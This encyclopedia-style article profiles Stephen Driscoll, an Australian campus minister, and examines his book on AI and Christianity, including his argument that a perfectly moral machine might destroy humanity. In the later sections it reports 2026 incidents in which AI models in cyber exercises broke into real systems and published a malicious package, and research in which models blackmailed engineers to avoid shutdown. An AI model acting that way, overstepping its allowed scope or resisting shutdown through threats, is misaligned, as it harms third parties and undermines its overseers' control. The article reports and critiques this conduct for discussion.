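# Stephen Driscoll: Australian campus minister and author on AI and Christianity

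## Education and campus ministry

Stephen Driscoll is an Australian campus minister who wrote *Made in Our Image* (2024), a book about artificial intelligence for Christian readers that won the Australian Christian Book of the Year award in 2025. He works at the Australian National University (ANU) in Canberra for the Australian Fellowship of Evangelical Students (AFES), which runs Christian groups on university campuses. He studied finance and then theology, and his biographies list no training in computer science. He has spent most of his career teaching the Bible to students. People read him on AI because he explains the technology in lay terms and examines its promises and its dangers, including human extinction, in light of Christian doctrine.

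The word "evangelical" in the name of Driscoll's employer refers to Protestants who give the Bible final authority and stress personal faith in Christ and the duty to tell others about it. UC FOCUS, a student group at the University of Canberra, across town from Driscoll's campus, publishes a fairly typical statement of evangelical beliefs. The group states that Scripture is divinely inspired and infallible, that everyone since the fall is guilty and subject to God's wrath, and that only the sacrificial death of Jesus, who rose bodily from the dead, can free people from that guilt. Driscoll's argument about a perfectly moral machine makes little sense without the belief in God's wrath.

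### Upbringing and finance

Driscoll's parents were Christians who took him to church and youth group. They chose a church whose members were mostly Indonesian, though they were not Indonesian themselves. Driscoll told Peter Orr in *God, artificial intelligence and you with Stephen Driscoll* (2024), a podcast from Moore Theological College's Centre for Christian Living, that his parents went there to be useful. He recalled that the congregation's median age was probably about 20, even when his parents were 50.

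He brought up the story twice in that conversation, first when asked how he became a Christian. Near the end, while describing the "unbundled life", his phrase for a life in which people pick what they want and no longer depend on family or community, he offered his parents as a counterexample. They had kept going to a church that did not always suit them because they thought it more meaningful to make sacrifices for other people.

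Despite his upbringing, Driscoll had his "own difficulties with Christianity", which he did not describe. He became more and more convinced of Christianity's truth in his late teens and early twenties.

Driscoll took a Bachelor of Commerce in finance and economics at the University of New South Wales (UNSW) and a master's in finance at the University of Sydney, according to an August 2016 author profile, the CASE Centre's *Stephen Driscoll*. He was also a head tutor in finance at Sydney, and then went into banking, though it is unclear how much banking he did. The biographical note under his article, the CASE Centre's *Humility, Impartiality, & Negative Gearing?* (2017), mentions a brief spell at a single investment bank, while his publisher's sales page, Matthias Media's *Made in Our Image*, lists investing roles with "a few banks". The earlier note is probably more reliable because it is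 more specific and closer to the events. He left banking for a student church.

### Apprenticeship and theological college

In Australian evangelical circles, a ministry apprenticeship is a trial period of full-time Christian work. The apprentice, often a recent graduate, joins a church or campus group for about two years, leading Bible studies, meeting people one to one and occasionally giving talks, supervised by an experienced minister. Apprentices do not earn a degree or become members of the clergy. The main purpose is to help the apprentice and the church or group find out whether the apprentice should go on to theological college.

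Driscoll did his two years with Campus Bible Study at UNSW, where he had taken his first degree. The group is a ministry of the university's Anglican chaplaincy and an affiliate of AFES. Its mission, according to its *About Us*, is to "evangelise, teach, train and send". The group owes much of its reputation to Phillip Jensen, a Bible teacher who came to the campus in 1975. In *12 Thoughts On The Christian Ministry That Revolutionised My Faith*, a former student who arrived in 1996 recalls that Jensen's teaching had shaped generations of students.

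Two people from this ministry have links to Driscoll's book, *Made in Our Image*. According to The Pastor's Heart, a podcast for church leaders, Tony Payne came to the ministry as an undergraduate and later ran Matthias Media, the Sydney evangelical house that published the book. Paul Grimmond, a former senior chaplain of the ministry, was dean of students at Moore College when he endorsed the book.

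Within Campus Bible Study, Driscoll worked on the team at Unichurch, an evangelical congregation of UNSW students and graduates. He looked after students and graduates who lived on campus or nearby. Unichurch meets at six on Sunday evenings in a campus theatre and runs small groups on weeknights. It also brings people together in twos and threes to read an account of Jesus' life.

By August 2016 Driscoll had finished his apprenticeship. He and his wife were "student ministers" at Unichurch, and he was studying for a Bachelor of Divinity at Moore. In Sydney a student minister is normally a theological student who works part-time in a congregation while training. The January 2017 note still describes him as a ministry trainee, most likely because somebody reused an old biography. His route was common. Simon Sheely, Unichurch's pastor, also did a traineeship at Campus Bible Study, studied at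 Moore and returned to a post on campus.

Moore Theological College belongs to the Anglican Diocese of Sydney and trains its clergy, along with people preparing to work in other churches, overseas missions and campus groups. Its theology is conservative evangelical and Reformed, a tradition that descends from John Calvin and stresses God's sovereignty and human sinfulness. Its teachers are also known for "biblical theology", which reads the Bible as a single story running from the creation of the world to the renewed world that Christians expect God to bring about at the end of history.

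Driscoll applies this way of reading to AI. The Bible does not mention neural networks, as he acknowledged to host Dominic Steele on The Pastor's Heart, in *The traumatic implications of artificial intelligence*, so nobody can settle the subject by quoting a verse. He asks how the Bible's whole story applies, and takes it in four parts: creation, sin, the cross and the new creation. Evangelicals well beyond Sydney use the same outline, so he may not have learned it at Moore, but a student there would have practised it a good deal.

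It is uncertain whether he finished the degree. Later biographical notes, such as the one in AP's *Book review*, John Short's review of Driscoll's book, list Moore as a place where he studied but name no qualification.

### Writing for *Case*

While studying theology, Driscoll wrote for *Case*, the quarterly magazine of the Centre for Christian Apologetics, Scholarship and Education (CASE). Trevor Cairney founded the centre in 2002 as a ministry of New College, an Anglican residential college at UNSW. Apologetics is the reasoned defence of Christian belief, but the CASE Centre's *About* describes a wider aim, to comment on social and academic questions and debate them with people of all persuasions. New College's *CASE Quarterly* describes a similar purpose for the magazine. In 2016 the centre introduced a team of regular columnists to cover eight standing topics, according to the CASE Centre's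 *Our Team*. Driscoll covered law, policy and justice.

His January 2017 article, *Humility, Impartiality, & Negative Gearing?*, discusses Australian housing tax. Negative gearing means borrowing to buy a rental property whose interest and other costs exceed the rent. The investor can deduct that loss from wages or other income and so pays less tax. If the property later sells at a profit, the capital gains discount generally exempts half of the gain from tax. Critics argue that the deduction and the discount together reward investors for running a property at a loss while they wait for its price to rise, and that the extra demand pushes out first-home buyers.

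Driscoll began by comparing housing in Australia and Germany. Sydney ranked as the second least affordable city in the world in 2016 and Melbourne as the fourth, whereas German house prices had fallen by 10 per cent in real terms over the thirty years to 2012, which he attributed to deliberate policy. He then chose two standards for judging the issue. In Philippians 2, Paul tells Christians to look to other people's interests as well as their own. The American philosopher John Rawls proposed that people judge political questions from behind a "veil of ignorance", as if they did not know their position in society. Driscoll saw the two as similar because both require people to set aside their own interests, which in housing are large for anyone who owns an investment property.

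Driscoll turned to economists for something close to an impartial opinion. The McKell Institute, an Australian think tank, had asked 51 of the country's leading economists whether they agreed that negative gearing and the capital gains discount are major tax distortions and lead to an inefficient allocation of resources. Thirty-two strongly agreed, 14 agreed, one disagreed and one strongly disagreed. Driscoll pointed out that the word "major" might have been expected to reduce support for the statement. He also cited an American radio discussion in which five economic experts, from the left to the far right, all favoured abolishing the tax deduction for interest. He thought the Reserve Bank, Australia's central bank, was unhappy with the system because of the risk to financial stability.

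He concluded that government policy, not the free market, was splitting Australians into a property-owning class and a class that was missing out. This looked to him like the favouritism that James condemns in chapter 2 of his New Testament letter, and he struggled to see the policy as "anything close to fair and moral".

The article's economic argument is stronger than its ethical one. When nine in ten economists agree that a tax rule wastes resources, that is good evidence that the rule is inefficient, but not evidence of who loses by it or whether the loss is unjust. Driscoll addresses those questions in a few sentences, relying on Rawls and James. The American comparison is also loose, because the best-known interest deduction in the United States goes to people who live in the homes they are paying off, and Australia gives those people no such deduction. But the column is short, and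 Driscoll carried its approach into the book. He takes up a technical subject, reports what the specialists think, and turns to the Bible for the part of the question that expertise cannot answer.

### AFES and the Australian National University

AFES has affiliated groups at universities around Australia. Muriel Porter, a writer on Australian Anglicanism, regards it as the country's predominant Christian student organisation, now that the older Student Christian Movement has gone and chaplaincies funded by Anglican dioceses have declined. Staff and students run public Bible talks, small Bible studies, prayer groups, mid-year conferences and events for people curious about Christianity. Each December AFES holds a National Training Event, with four or five days of teaching followed by several days of mission in which students use the training. AFES's *International students* says the groups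 aim to equip students "to know Jesus and make him known on campus".

The ANU group is called FOCUS, which stands for Fellowship of Christian University Students in AFES's *Affiliate Annual Campus Reports* (2024). The name can mislead, because at most Australian universities FOCUS is the AFES community for international students, and the "O" stands for "Overseas". The ANU group welcomes any student at the university. One year, as advertised in FOCUS's *ANU Canberra*, it greeted new students with a "Reverse Dinner" of free ice-cream in the campus amphitheatre followed by a meal in small groups around the city. It also ran a camp on questions such as whether the world will continue forever.

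No published biography gives the year Driscoll moved to Canberra. He was still in Sydney in August 2016, but he was at ANU by the time he wrote *Made in Our Image*, around 2023. In the book, he says he works at the university and serves FOCUS.

He told Orr that his job is both to train Christian students and help them grow, and to reach out to the far larger number of students who are not Christians. His publisher says he also teaches ministry apprentices, as he himself was a decade or so ago. According to Steele, he focuses on postgraduates and academics. His work at ANU is probably much like that of Campus Bible Study at UNSW, where lecturers, researchers and support staff meet in groups to read the Bible and pray, or to explore how Christian claims stand up in academic life.

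Richard Chin, the national director of AFES, is also a staff worker at ANU, according to a profile from St Thomas, an Australian church. Chin, whose organisation employs Driscoll, also endorsed Driscoll's *Made in Our Image*.

Driscoll's job title varies between sources. Matthias Media calls him a "pastor", The Gospel Coalition's *Stephen Driscoll* calls him a "university minister", and Premier Christianity's *Stephen Driscoll* calls him a "university campus minister". The reviewer Collie (2026), in *Stephen Driscoll*, calls him a "staff worker". This last title is the most exact, because AFES employs him, full-time according to Short's review, to work with a Christian group at a university. "Pastor" fairly describes much of his work, but it may suggest that he has his own congregation, and none of these biographies mentions one. He and his family attend Crossroads Christian Church in Belconnen,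 in Canberra's north.

Driscoll's campus work also shapes his worries about AI. When Steele asked how writing about AI had affected him, he said he found something scary in it, as in any new technology, and could imagine his parents worrying in the same way when the internet arrived. He said he was concerned for young people, who live in a different world from the one he grew up in, and wanted to help them keep "thinking biblically and faithfully" as it keeps changing.

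## How he came to write a book on AI

Driscoll was reading about AI long before he had any professional reason to. He traces his interest to around 2008, when he came across the warnings of Stephen Hawking and Bill Joy and the optimism of Ray Kurzweil. Hawking, the British physicist, feared that thinking machines could displace humans. Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, had argued in 2000 that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology might make people an endangered species. Kurzweil, an American inventor, expected people to merge with their machines and escape most of the limits of biology. Driscoll says he also saw *Terminator 2* at some point.

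The date is probably loose, since Hawking's best-known warning about AI came in 2014. Driscoll seems to be describing several years of reading.

The private interest became part of his job when students and everyone else started talking about AI. On a British podcast, Solas' *Evangelism in the Age of AI*, he said that his ministry trains Christians to think about a changing world, so its topics change each year, and AI became one the staff could not avoid. In 2026 he gave Christopher Watkin of The Gospel Coalition two reasons for writing a book about it. One was that new technologies reshape practical things like parenting, marriage and church. The main one was that Christians are bad at connecting an ancient Bible to modern life and need the practice. He argued that if the Bible has wisdom to offer on a subject as new as AI, readers can trust it on other modern subjects too. AI is partly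 a test case for him, which helps explain why the book spends so many pages on how to read Scripture.

### Three exchanges with a machine

Driscoll also describes three moments that convinced him modern AI is intelligent, though he does not name the systems he used. In the first, he told a neural network that he was born in the southern hemisphere and grew up near an airport and a busy port. It correctly guessed that he came from near Port Botany in Sydney. In the second, he chatted with an AI for an afternoon and then asked it for his Myers-Briggs type (one of 16 categories in a popular personality questionnaire), which it got right. In the third, he explained his own view on a complex subject, using analogies and definitions he had never seen in print. He thought the AI grasped his point, and its objections sharpened his thinking.

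These exchanges don't prove much. Few English-speaking cities south of the equator have a major airport beside a major port, and Sydney is the best known of them. A blind guess at a personality type would be right about one time in 16, but the AI had an afternoon of conversation to draw on, and many people get a different type when they retake the questionnaire. The third exchange is the most interesting, because the AI probably could not have repeated a stored answer. But Driscoll doesn't say what the view was or what the AI replied, and an idea he had never seen in print may still resemble something in the training data. He also recounts the successes he remembered without counting the failures. By 2026 he had better evidence, pointing out to Watkin that AI could win gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which sets new problems every year.

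### Matthias Media and the making of the book

Driscoll's publisher, Matthias Media, grew from the ministry of St Matthias, an Anglican church in Centennial Park, Sydney. Many of its resources began as material for Campus Bible Study, where Driscoll later did his apprenticeship. According to Phillip Jensen's website, he founded the company in 1987 as the publishing arm of the St Matthias ministries, but according to Matthias Media's staff page, Tony Payne founded it in 1988. Both accounts could be fair if Jensen led the ministry that wanted a press and Payne set it up. By 2001 it was the largest evangelical publisher in Australia and had published more than 100 books.

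Its main readers are committed Christians. Matthias Media's *Mission and Convictions* describes the company's work as training Christians, "especially leaders", to make disciples. The company rejects any view that puts the Bible under the authority of the church or of scholarship. It also opposes the "prosperity gospel" and the "social gospel" because it believes both try to bring the blessings of the next age into this one.

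Driscoll's book fits that list. He asks readers to give Scripture the first and final word over reason, tradition, experience and intuition, and he compares the health and wealth promised from AI with a hope that lies beyond history. He also greets doubters and unbelievers, and imagines one of them finding the book in the backyard after it fell out of a cargo plane. Such a reader could learn a good deal from the history and the explanation of neural networks, but most of the argument depends on accepting the Bible's authority.

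Driscoll wrote the book quickly. Its web sources are marked as accessed on 5 December 2023, about a year after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and parts of the text describe the state of AI in early 2024. A bookseller's listing dates the paperback to 1 May 2024, and by 22 May Driscoll had discussed it on The Pastor's Heart. Neither he nor his publisher appears to have said publicly who first proposed the book. OpenAI's image generator, DALL·E 3, produced the robot on the cover.

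Tim Challies, a Canadian pastor and blogger who has written his own book on digital life, wrote the foreword. He observed that most Christians had failed to ask hard questions when the internet, social media and the mobile phone arrived, and argued that they owed it to God and to one another to ask them about AI. He also called AI's early results "often underwhelming".

The book has seven chapters and an appendix, and is a little under 200 pages long. The first chapter is about technological revolutions in general, and the second explains AI. The next four cover creation, sin, the cross and the new creation in turn. Chapter seven gives eight pages of advice on using AI wisely, and the appendix returns to technology and social change.

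### Principles before tips

The advice is brief because Driscoll expects tips to go out of date. He suggests that an early book about the internet might have taught people to search with Yahoo! or choose a Myspace username, when they needed a way of thinking about the internet and their lives. He also does not trust detailed forecasts. When Joseph Glidden twisted barbs into wire in 1873 to keep his cattle in, nobody could have foreseen that barbed wire would help defending troops hold their ground in the First World War.

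His model for a better approach is a group of Amish people in Pennsylvania, a traditional Christian community that limits its use of modern technology. They rejected radio and television because people who stayed at home to listen or watch would stop visiting one another and so would not know when a neighbour needed help. Driscoll concludes that a community with a firm sense of what matters can judge an invention without being expert in it. He grew up in Sydney with a PlayStation 3 and used to find the Amish rather silly, but he now thinks they may have understood radio and television sooner than most people.

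The example is good, but it does not separate principles from forecasts as cleanly as Driscoll suggests. The Amish rule worked because the group also correctly predicted that people with televisions would stay at home. The effects of AI are harder to predict. A translation program might help someone talk to a neighbour who speaks another language, but a chatbot might give the same person a reason not to talk to neighbours at all. A Christian who cares about visiting still has to find out which happens more.

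### The "tech realist"

Matthias Media, the book's publisher, calls Driscoll a "self-confessed 'tech realist'" in its description of the book. In the first chapter he places himself between Christians who are optimistic about technology and those who are pessimistic. Optimists stress that God rules over everything, including technology, and made people to be creative. Pessimists stress the fall, the first human rebellion against God, and the evil uses people have found for tools since. Driscoll thinks what both groups affirm is true but incomplete.

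He makes the case with a deliberately dull technology, load distribution. Noah's ark had to bear the weight of its walls, passengers and animals, and it saved lives. The builders of the Tower of Babel used the same kind of knowledge to reach for heaven in defiance of God. Roman soldiers used it to hold Jesus up on a cross. God brought good out of the last two, but Driscoll writes that this does not make him "a crucifixion optimist". He then asks, rhetorically, whether the reader is for or against load distribution.

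Driscoll calls technology a gift from God and tells readers to thank God for it. He believes that everything people invent was already possible when God made the world, including powering a city with a handful of uranium. He reads Genesis 2 as describing an unfinished garden that needed human labour. His favourite text here is Isaiah 28, where farmers know to beat out dill with a stick rather than crush it under a cartwheel, and the prophet credits that knowledge to God. Driscoll also lists harmful inventions, including sarin gas, landmines and the many innovations behind the Atlantic slave trade, before returning to the Roman roads, sailing ships and printing presses that carried Christianity as far as Australia.

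The comparison with load distribution is limited because that category covers every building and bridge, so nobody can be for or against it. Sarin gas is a much narrower invention, and most people can be against it. The important question is where AI falls between the two, and the ark example doesn't settle it. Driscoll's own rule, to take each technology on its merits, allows a verdict on AI. He has since given one, telling Watkin in 2026 that he was more an optimist about AI than a pessimist, though he also said that his study of the Bible had not made him an "AI optimist" or a "doomer".

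### Four parts of one story

Driscoll reaches a judgement by working through the framework of creation, sin, the cross and the new creation. He offers it as a way to avoid two bad habits. Some Christians, finding no verse on a modern problem, think about it exactly as their unbelieving neighbours do. Others wait for private guidance through dreams, nudges or feelings of certainty. In both cases, Driscoll expects the next generation to lose interest in the faith because the Bible no longer visibly affects how their parents live.

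Each part raises a different question about AI. Creation leads him to ask what a human being is, and sin leads him to ask what people will do with more power. The cross leads him to consider whether a machine with good morals would be safe, and the new creation whether the future that AI offers is worth hoping for. In the 2026 interview he said that the parts lead to very different conclusions when taken on their own, and that people go wrong by following one and forgetting the others.

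Stephen McAlpine, a pastor who reviewed Driscoll's work, called the framework basic biblical theology but thought Driscoll applied it deftly. The framework makes it harder to ignore half the evidence, but it gives no rule for weighing its four parts against each other, so a Christian with a darker view of human nature could use it and end up a pessimist.

### How he explains AI

Driscoll looked up "intelligence" in the *Concise Oxford English Dictionary* and found that the definitions were circular, with intelligence explained by knowledge, knowledge by information, and information by knowledge. He settled on defining an intelligent being as one that can acquire knowledge and apply it to solve problems. A database does the first well and a calculator does the second, but he counts neither as intelligent. The more complex and varied the knowledge and the problems, the greater the intelligence.

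This is a workable definition. It makes intelligence a matter of degree, so a spam filter that learns from examples can have a little of it. Driscoll also deliberately leaves out consciousness and personhood, which later lets him accept that machines are intelligent but deny that they are persons.

Driscoll does not always distinguish clearly between AI's ability and its status. Hockridge (2024), in *Should we fear AI?*, noticed that Driscoll describes AI in one place as "us (humans)" without our limited brains and erratic memories, and elsewhere as closer to a "smart calculator" than to a human person. The two descriptions are compatible, since the first is about ability and the second about status. But "smart calculator" is an odd phrase for an author whose second chapter is titled "More than a calculator".

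Driscoll begins his history of AI with programmers who tried to build intelligence by writing long lists of "if" statements, which told the computer what to do in each situation. He told Peter Orr on the Centre for Christian Living podcast that such a program was never more intelligent than its programmers and was usually much less so. It could not even tell a cat from a dog, because every rule had exceptions.

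A neural network, by contrast, consists of a very large number of simple units joined by connections of varying strength. A language model of this kind reads a large slice of the internet and repeatedly tries to predict the next piece of text. After each attempt, the training process strengthens or weakens the connections to make the next prediction slightly better. Nobody writes down what each connection should do. In his review for The Daily Declaration, *The Important New Book Helping Christians Make Sense of AI* (2024), Akos Balogh praised Driscoll for explaining this in terms a great-aunt would understand.

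Driscoll compares the layers of a network to the floors of a skyscraper. On The Pastor's Heart he suggested that the lower layers might handle commas and spelling, the middle ones tone or sarcasm, and the highest ones a writer's worldview or flaws in an argument. This is a reasonable first picture, but real networks are messier, and a single artificial neuron often responds to several unrelated things.

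His best explanation corrects the common belief that a chatbot stores the internet and looks things up. Orr admitted to having made this mistake, and Driscoll asked him to imagine a network learning to add. It could begin by memorising that 1 + 1 = 2 and 2 + 1 = 3, but it would run out of memory long before it reached sums in the billions. He is right, since a table of every sum of two numbers from 0 to 999 needs a million entries, and one for numbers of up to nine digits needs a billion billion. The method children learn at school needs only the 100 sums of single digits and a rule for carrying. A network with limited memory does better to find a principle, and Driscoll thinks a large language model has found millions of them, about grammar, tone, calculus and much else. It still memorises some facts, such as the capital of France.

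He calls this discovery of principles "grokking", using the word more loosely than researchers generally do, though this doesn't weaken the explanation. Researchers generally use it for cases in which a network first memorises its training examples and then, after much more training, quite suddenly starts to get new examples right.

Driscoll made a clearer mistake about chess when he told Orr that Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, ran what is formally a "Monte Carlo simulation", trying an enormous number of options and picking the best. A Monte Carlo method relies on random samples, such as playing thousands of random games from a position and counting the wins. Deep Blue instead searched systematically through possible moves and replies, followed some lines further than others, and scored the positions it reached. Its builders Murray Campbell,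 Hoane and Hsu (2001) attribute its success to a special search chip, massively parallel hardware, search extensions, a complex evaluation function and a database of grandmaster games.

Monte Carlo methods did become important in Go, a board game with far more possible moves. AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, combined neural networks with a form of Monte Carlo search. Driscoll contrasts AlphaGo with Deep Blue, so he applied the term to the wrong machine. He also exaggerated when he said that a few moves of Go offer more options than there are atoms in the universe. By the usual estimate of the number of atoms, it takes a little over 30 moves. His main point still holds, because Deep Blue relied heavily on chess knowledge that people had built into it, while AlphaGo learned much of its judgement from examples and from playing itself.

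### A test for an "extremely intelligent" machine

In the first chapter, Driscoll imagines a machine he would call extremely intelligent. A physicist explains a new theorem in string theory to a computer. The computer answers 30 precise follow-up questions correctly, then correctly applies the theory to black holes on its first attempt. When Driscoll wrote the book, he judged the best AI to be "far short of this".

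AI has come closer to it since, and the Olympiad medals are one sign of this. In 2026 Driscoll told Watkin that AI would get a perfect score on almost anything students at his university have to hand in. He also cited a graph from METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI can complete, which showed the systems going from tasks of a few seconds to tasks of about four hours.

The medals are the nearest comparison, but the tasks differ. Driscoll's machine has to understand a new idea from one person's explanation and apply it correctly to another field on the first attempt. An Olympiad problem is new to the contestants, but it is precisely stated, and its setters already know a solution. Success is also much easier to confirm in mathematics, because a judge can check a proof line by line, while a new claim about black holes may have no agreed answer to check it against.

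So winning a gold medal does not pass Driscoll's test, though it meets the second half of his definition of intelligence, because the machine has to apply what it has learned to problems it has not seen. Driscoll had expected quick progress, and warned in the same chapter that his snapshot of AI might soon look "hopelessly dated" and that the best systems then were probably only a hint of what would come within two, three or five years.

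## What he argues about AI's dangers, and the objections

Driscoll's most ambitious argument about AI's dangers concerns existential risk, or threats to human survival, and comes in the book's fifth chapter, on the cross. He explained it in two 2024 interviews, with Peter Orr for the Centre for Christian Living and with Dominic Steele in The Pastor's Heart's *What morality should we teach artificial intelligence?* The argument starts from a standard problem in AI safety and ends with the death of Jesus, and its early steps are much stronger than its last.

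### From food production to the cross

In 1979 a robot that moved heavy car parts struck and killed Robert Williams, a worker at a Ford factory. By Driscoll's account, the robot kept stacking parts for an hour before anyone found him. It was too simple to follow a principle like "don't kill people". More capable machines will need such principles, and Driscoll doubts that anyone knows how to build them in.

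Suppose people tell a powerful AI to produce more food. More food requires more farmland, and people are in the way, so the system gets rid of them. Removing people is a sub-goal, an intermediate aim that a system adopts to reach the aim it was given. A system could do this without malice if it had a goal and enough power to pursue it.

Driscoll thinks forbidding the harmful sub-goals won't be enough, because the list of prohibitions will always be too short. He compares it to the tax code, which keeps growing and still has gaps. He also draws a religious lesson, telling Steele that "legalism never works" because rules reduce sin but people still find ways around them.

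Developers therefore try to give the machine a purpose or a sense of right and wrong, so that it can handle cases nobody foresaw. But people disagree about what human life is for. Some want to eat, drink and be merry, while others want to glorify God and enjoy him forever, and a programmer would have to choose between them.

They disagree about morality too, and Driscoll describes three positions. A modernist believes in one true morality that people can work out scientifically. Driscoll asks where that morality could come from in a world of unguided physics and evolution. A postmodernist allows different truths in different places, and so cannot tell anyone that their conduct is wrong. A "consensus optimist" hopes that people share enough moral ground to build on. Driscoll replies that the powerful and the powerless in Jerusalem agreed that Jesus should be crucified.

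Driscoll is also not reassured by the idea of letting an AI work out human values by watching people. In an extract from the book's chapter on sin (Driscoll, 2025, in *Australian Christian Book of the Year 2025*), he pointed out that people in rich countries spend more on gambling than on aid, and asked what an observant AI would conclude.

Driscoll thinks a truly moral machine might also be dangerous, though most people who worry about extinction fear an immoral one. He points to Genesis 6, where God sees that human hearts are wicked and resolves to blot people out, and to Romans 1, where God's wrath is revealed against human unrighteousness. A machine that was "purely holy and righteous and good" might see people the same way. His other example is Ultron, an AI in an Avengers film that decides to destroy humanity after spending a few seconds on the internet.

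If justice alone would condemn everyone, people also need mercy, and Driscoll finds the two together only at the cross. In his account, God punishes human wickedness but bears the punishment himself in the person of his Son, and so can offer mercy without pretending that the wrong did not matter.

### The early steps and the evidence of 2026

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported in September 2026 on four incidents that are relevant to the first two steps. During cybersecurity exercises, its models had to retrieve secret information from a target machine. Testers told them they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open, and the models broke into real systems.

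The worst case shows how sub-goals accumulate, and nobody had asked for any of the steps Claude Mythos 5 took. The model set out to plant a malicious package in PyPI, the public repository for most Python software. It needed an email address to open an account and a phone number to get the address, so it tried to use payment credentials and looked for cryptocurrency to buy a number. When that failed, it found a disposable email service, opened the account and published the package. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database.

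The prompts did not say which systems were off limits, and Anthropic had never tested an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within its scope. This resembles Driscoll's point about the tax code. But the testers had asked for a cyberattack. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempt to hide, and in reruns Mythos 5 stopped when it had unambiguous proof that the internet was real. The incidents support Driscoll's claim that a machine can do harm while pursuing an ordinary goal, but they are weak evidence that one would wipe out humanity in the process.

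The company's own researchers agree with him about rules. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) write that they "obviously can't enumerate" every situation in which a model might misbehave. They were working on fictional dilemmas in which older Claude models had sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. Training one model on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting similar temptations cut its rate of misconduct only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the examples also included reasoning about ethics, the rate fell to about 3 per cent. Training on a much smaller set of conversations, in which the model advised a person facing a dilemma, worked as well on the test and carried over better to other situations.

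So the move from rules to moral reasoning, Driscoll's third step, seems to help. The result also suggests that he overstates the importance of moral disagreement. Anthropic did not have to settle the purpose of human life to reduce blackmail. Modernists, postmodernists and consensus optimists would nearly all agree that an AI should not clear people off the land to grow wheat. The crucifixion shows that a consensus can be badly wrong, but not that it usually is. Disagreement matters more for questions like abortion or free speech, which do not threaten the species. Still, better training has not solved the problem. Anthropic credits these methods with improving its models since Claude Opus 4.5, but the later Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 both attacked real systems.

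Somebody also has to choose the morality. In January 2026 Anthropic published *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith et al., 2026), which describes the values the company wants Claude to have. In *The Moral Education of an Alien Mind*, Rozenshtein (2026) noted that Anthropic's own decision-making has final authority under the document. Driscoll asks whose view goes into the machine, and in this case it is Anthropic's, which many people will find uncomfortable.

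The theologian Charles Sherlock objected to Driscoll's treatment of the three moral schools when he reviewed the book in July 2026 for the journal of ISCAST, an Australian organisation concerned with Christianity and science. Sherlock thought it read as if the schools, and the long tradition of moral reflection, contained nothing of worth. Driscoll's interviews partly support this criticism. Many atheist philosophers defend objective moral truths, and Driscoll dismisses that position with a question. He also named Sam Harris, the American atheist writer, as a consensus optimist who gives up "hard objective truth", though Harris is best known for arguing that science can discover moral truths.

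### Would a righteous machine punish us?

The last step moves from recognising wrongdoing to being angry about it, and from anger to destroying the wrongdoers, but neither move is automatic. A woman who sees her neighbour cheat on his taxes can disapprove strongly and do nothing, because she does not think it is her place to punish him. Paul similarly tells Christians in Romans 12 to leave vengeance to God. In Genesis 6, God acts as the maker and judge of the human race, and a righteous machine would presumably know that it is neither.

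Righteousness in the Bible, Driscoll's own source, also includes mercy. Micah tells people to do justice and to love kindness, and Jesus blesses the merciful. By that standard, a machine that was just but never merciful would have only part of a morality, so it would not be "purely holy and righteous and good".

Steele suggested that an AI would wipe people out "rather than send a son". Driscoll called this a curious thought to explore. He said the Trinity allows God to be both just and merciful, because Jesus was both God and man and could stand in people's place. He was "a bit dubious" that anyone could duplicate that with a language model. He seems to think that mercy is just only if somebody bears the penalty, and that a machine can't bear it.

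But Christians cannot bear the penalty for one another either, and Jesus still tells them to forgive. They rely on what God has done and do not have to repeat it. A machine that had learned Christian ethics could follow the same instruction. Some developers already aim at something like this. Amanda Askell of Anthropic told Axios in *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026) that when Claude says something hard to hear, it should do so out of care and without harshness. Her statement describes an aim and does not show that the model has mercy in any deeper sense.

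A narrower version of Driscoll's warning holds up against the objections. A machine that cared intensely about one wrong, such as cruelty to animals, and thought itself entitled to stop it by force could be very dangerous. Driscoll is right that "make it moral" is not a complete safety plan, but his argument does not show that a machine with a complete morality would want people dead.

Reviewers disagree about this chapter more than any other. Stephen McAlpine called it the highlight of the book because it sets the wisdom and love of God against the hope that clever people will fix everything. Matt Smith, for The Gospel Coalition Australia, praised the book overall but found this chapter unclear and the most speculative, and could not tell which principles the cross supplied or how they applied to AI. Smith works for AFES, as Driscoll does, so he had no obvious reason to judge it harshly.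 Daniel Lowe, whose review appeared alongside Sherlock's, thought this chapter and the next were more like "an evangelistic presentation illustrated by AI anecdotes". McAlpine was judging the theology, while Smith and Lowe wanted to know how it related to AI. Smith and Lowe have the better case on that question, because the chapter connects the cross to AI mainly through the righteous machine, which is the weakest step in its argument.

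Sherlock objected to the theology. He accepts that Jesus died in people's place but warned that overemphasizing punishment comes close to portraying God as an abuser of his son. Driscoll's account to Orr partly answers this, since he described Father and Son acting together and God offering mercy "in his own person".

### More power for sinful people

The chapter on sin has a simpler argument. Driscoll told Orr that sin is constant and technology is a "force multiplier". A man can harm his brother with a stick, but he could do far more harm with a nuclear weapon. On The Pastor's Heart, Driscoll asked what people would do with a nuclear weapon in heaven, and guessed that they would put on a fireworks show or leave it alone.

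His main example is surveillance. He thought the Stasi, the East German secret police, could tap about 50 phones at once, whereas America's National Security Agency can apparently listen to millions. He added that one superpower of over a billion people, evidently China, has half the world's CCTV cameras. AI would let a government process all those calls and pictures without a huge staff. Fifty looks low for a service with some 90,000 full-time staff, but his point depends only on the fact that a person once had to listen to each call. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described operations the company had disrupted in seven areas of misuse, including surveillance.

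Surveillance is frightening because it gives far more power to the state than to the people it watches. Multiplication is therefore not quite the right picture of what AI does, since doubling everyone's power would also let citizens hide twice as well.

Driscoll also thinks people have put their sin into the machines. The computer scientist Yann LeCun had argued that AI would not have destructive emotions unless somebody built them in. Driscoll answers that nobody needed to, because a system that learns to predict the internet's comment sections must learn a lot about envy and rage. He told Steele that early chatbots were "debaucherous", and that companies then paid people to rate the answers, which produced people-pleasers. He compares this to the prodigal son becoming the older brother. He assumes too quickly that a system that can predict envy also has it, since a novelist can write a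 jealous character without being jealous, though a chatbot's insult may hurt just as much either way.

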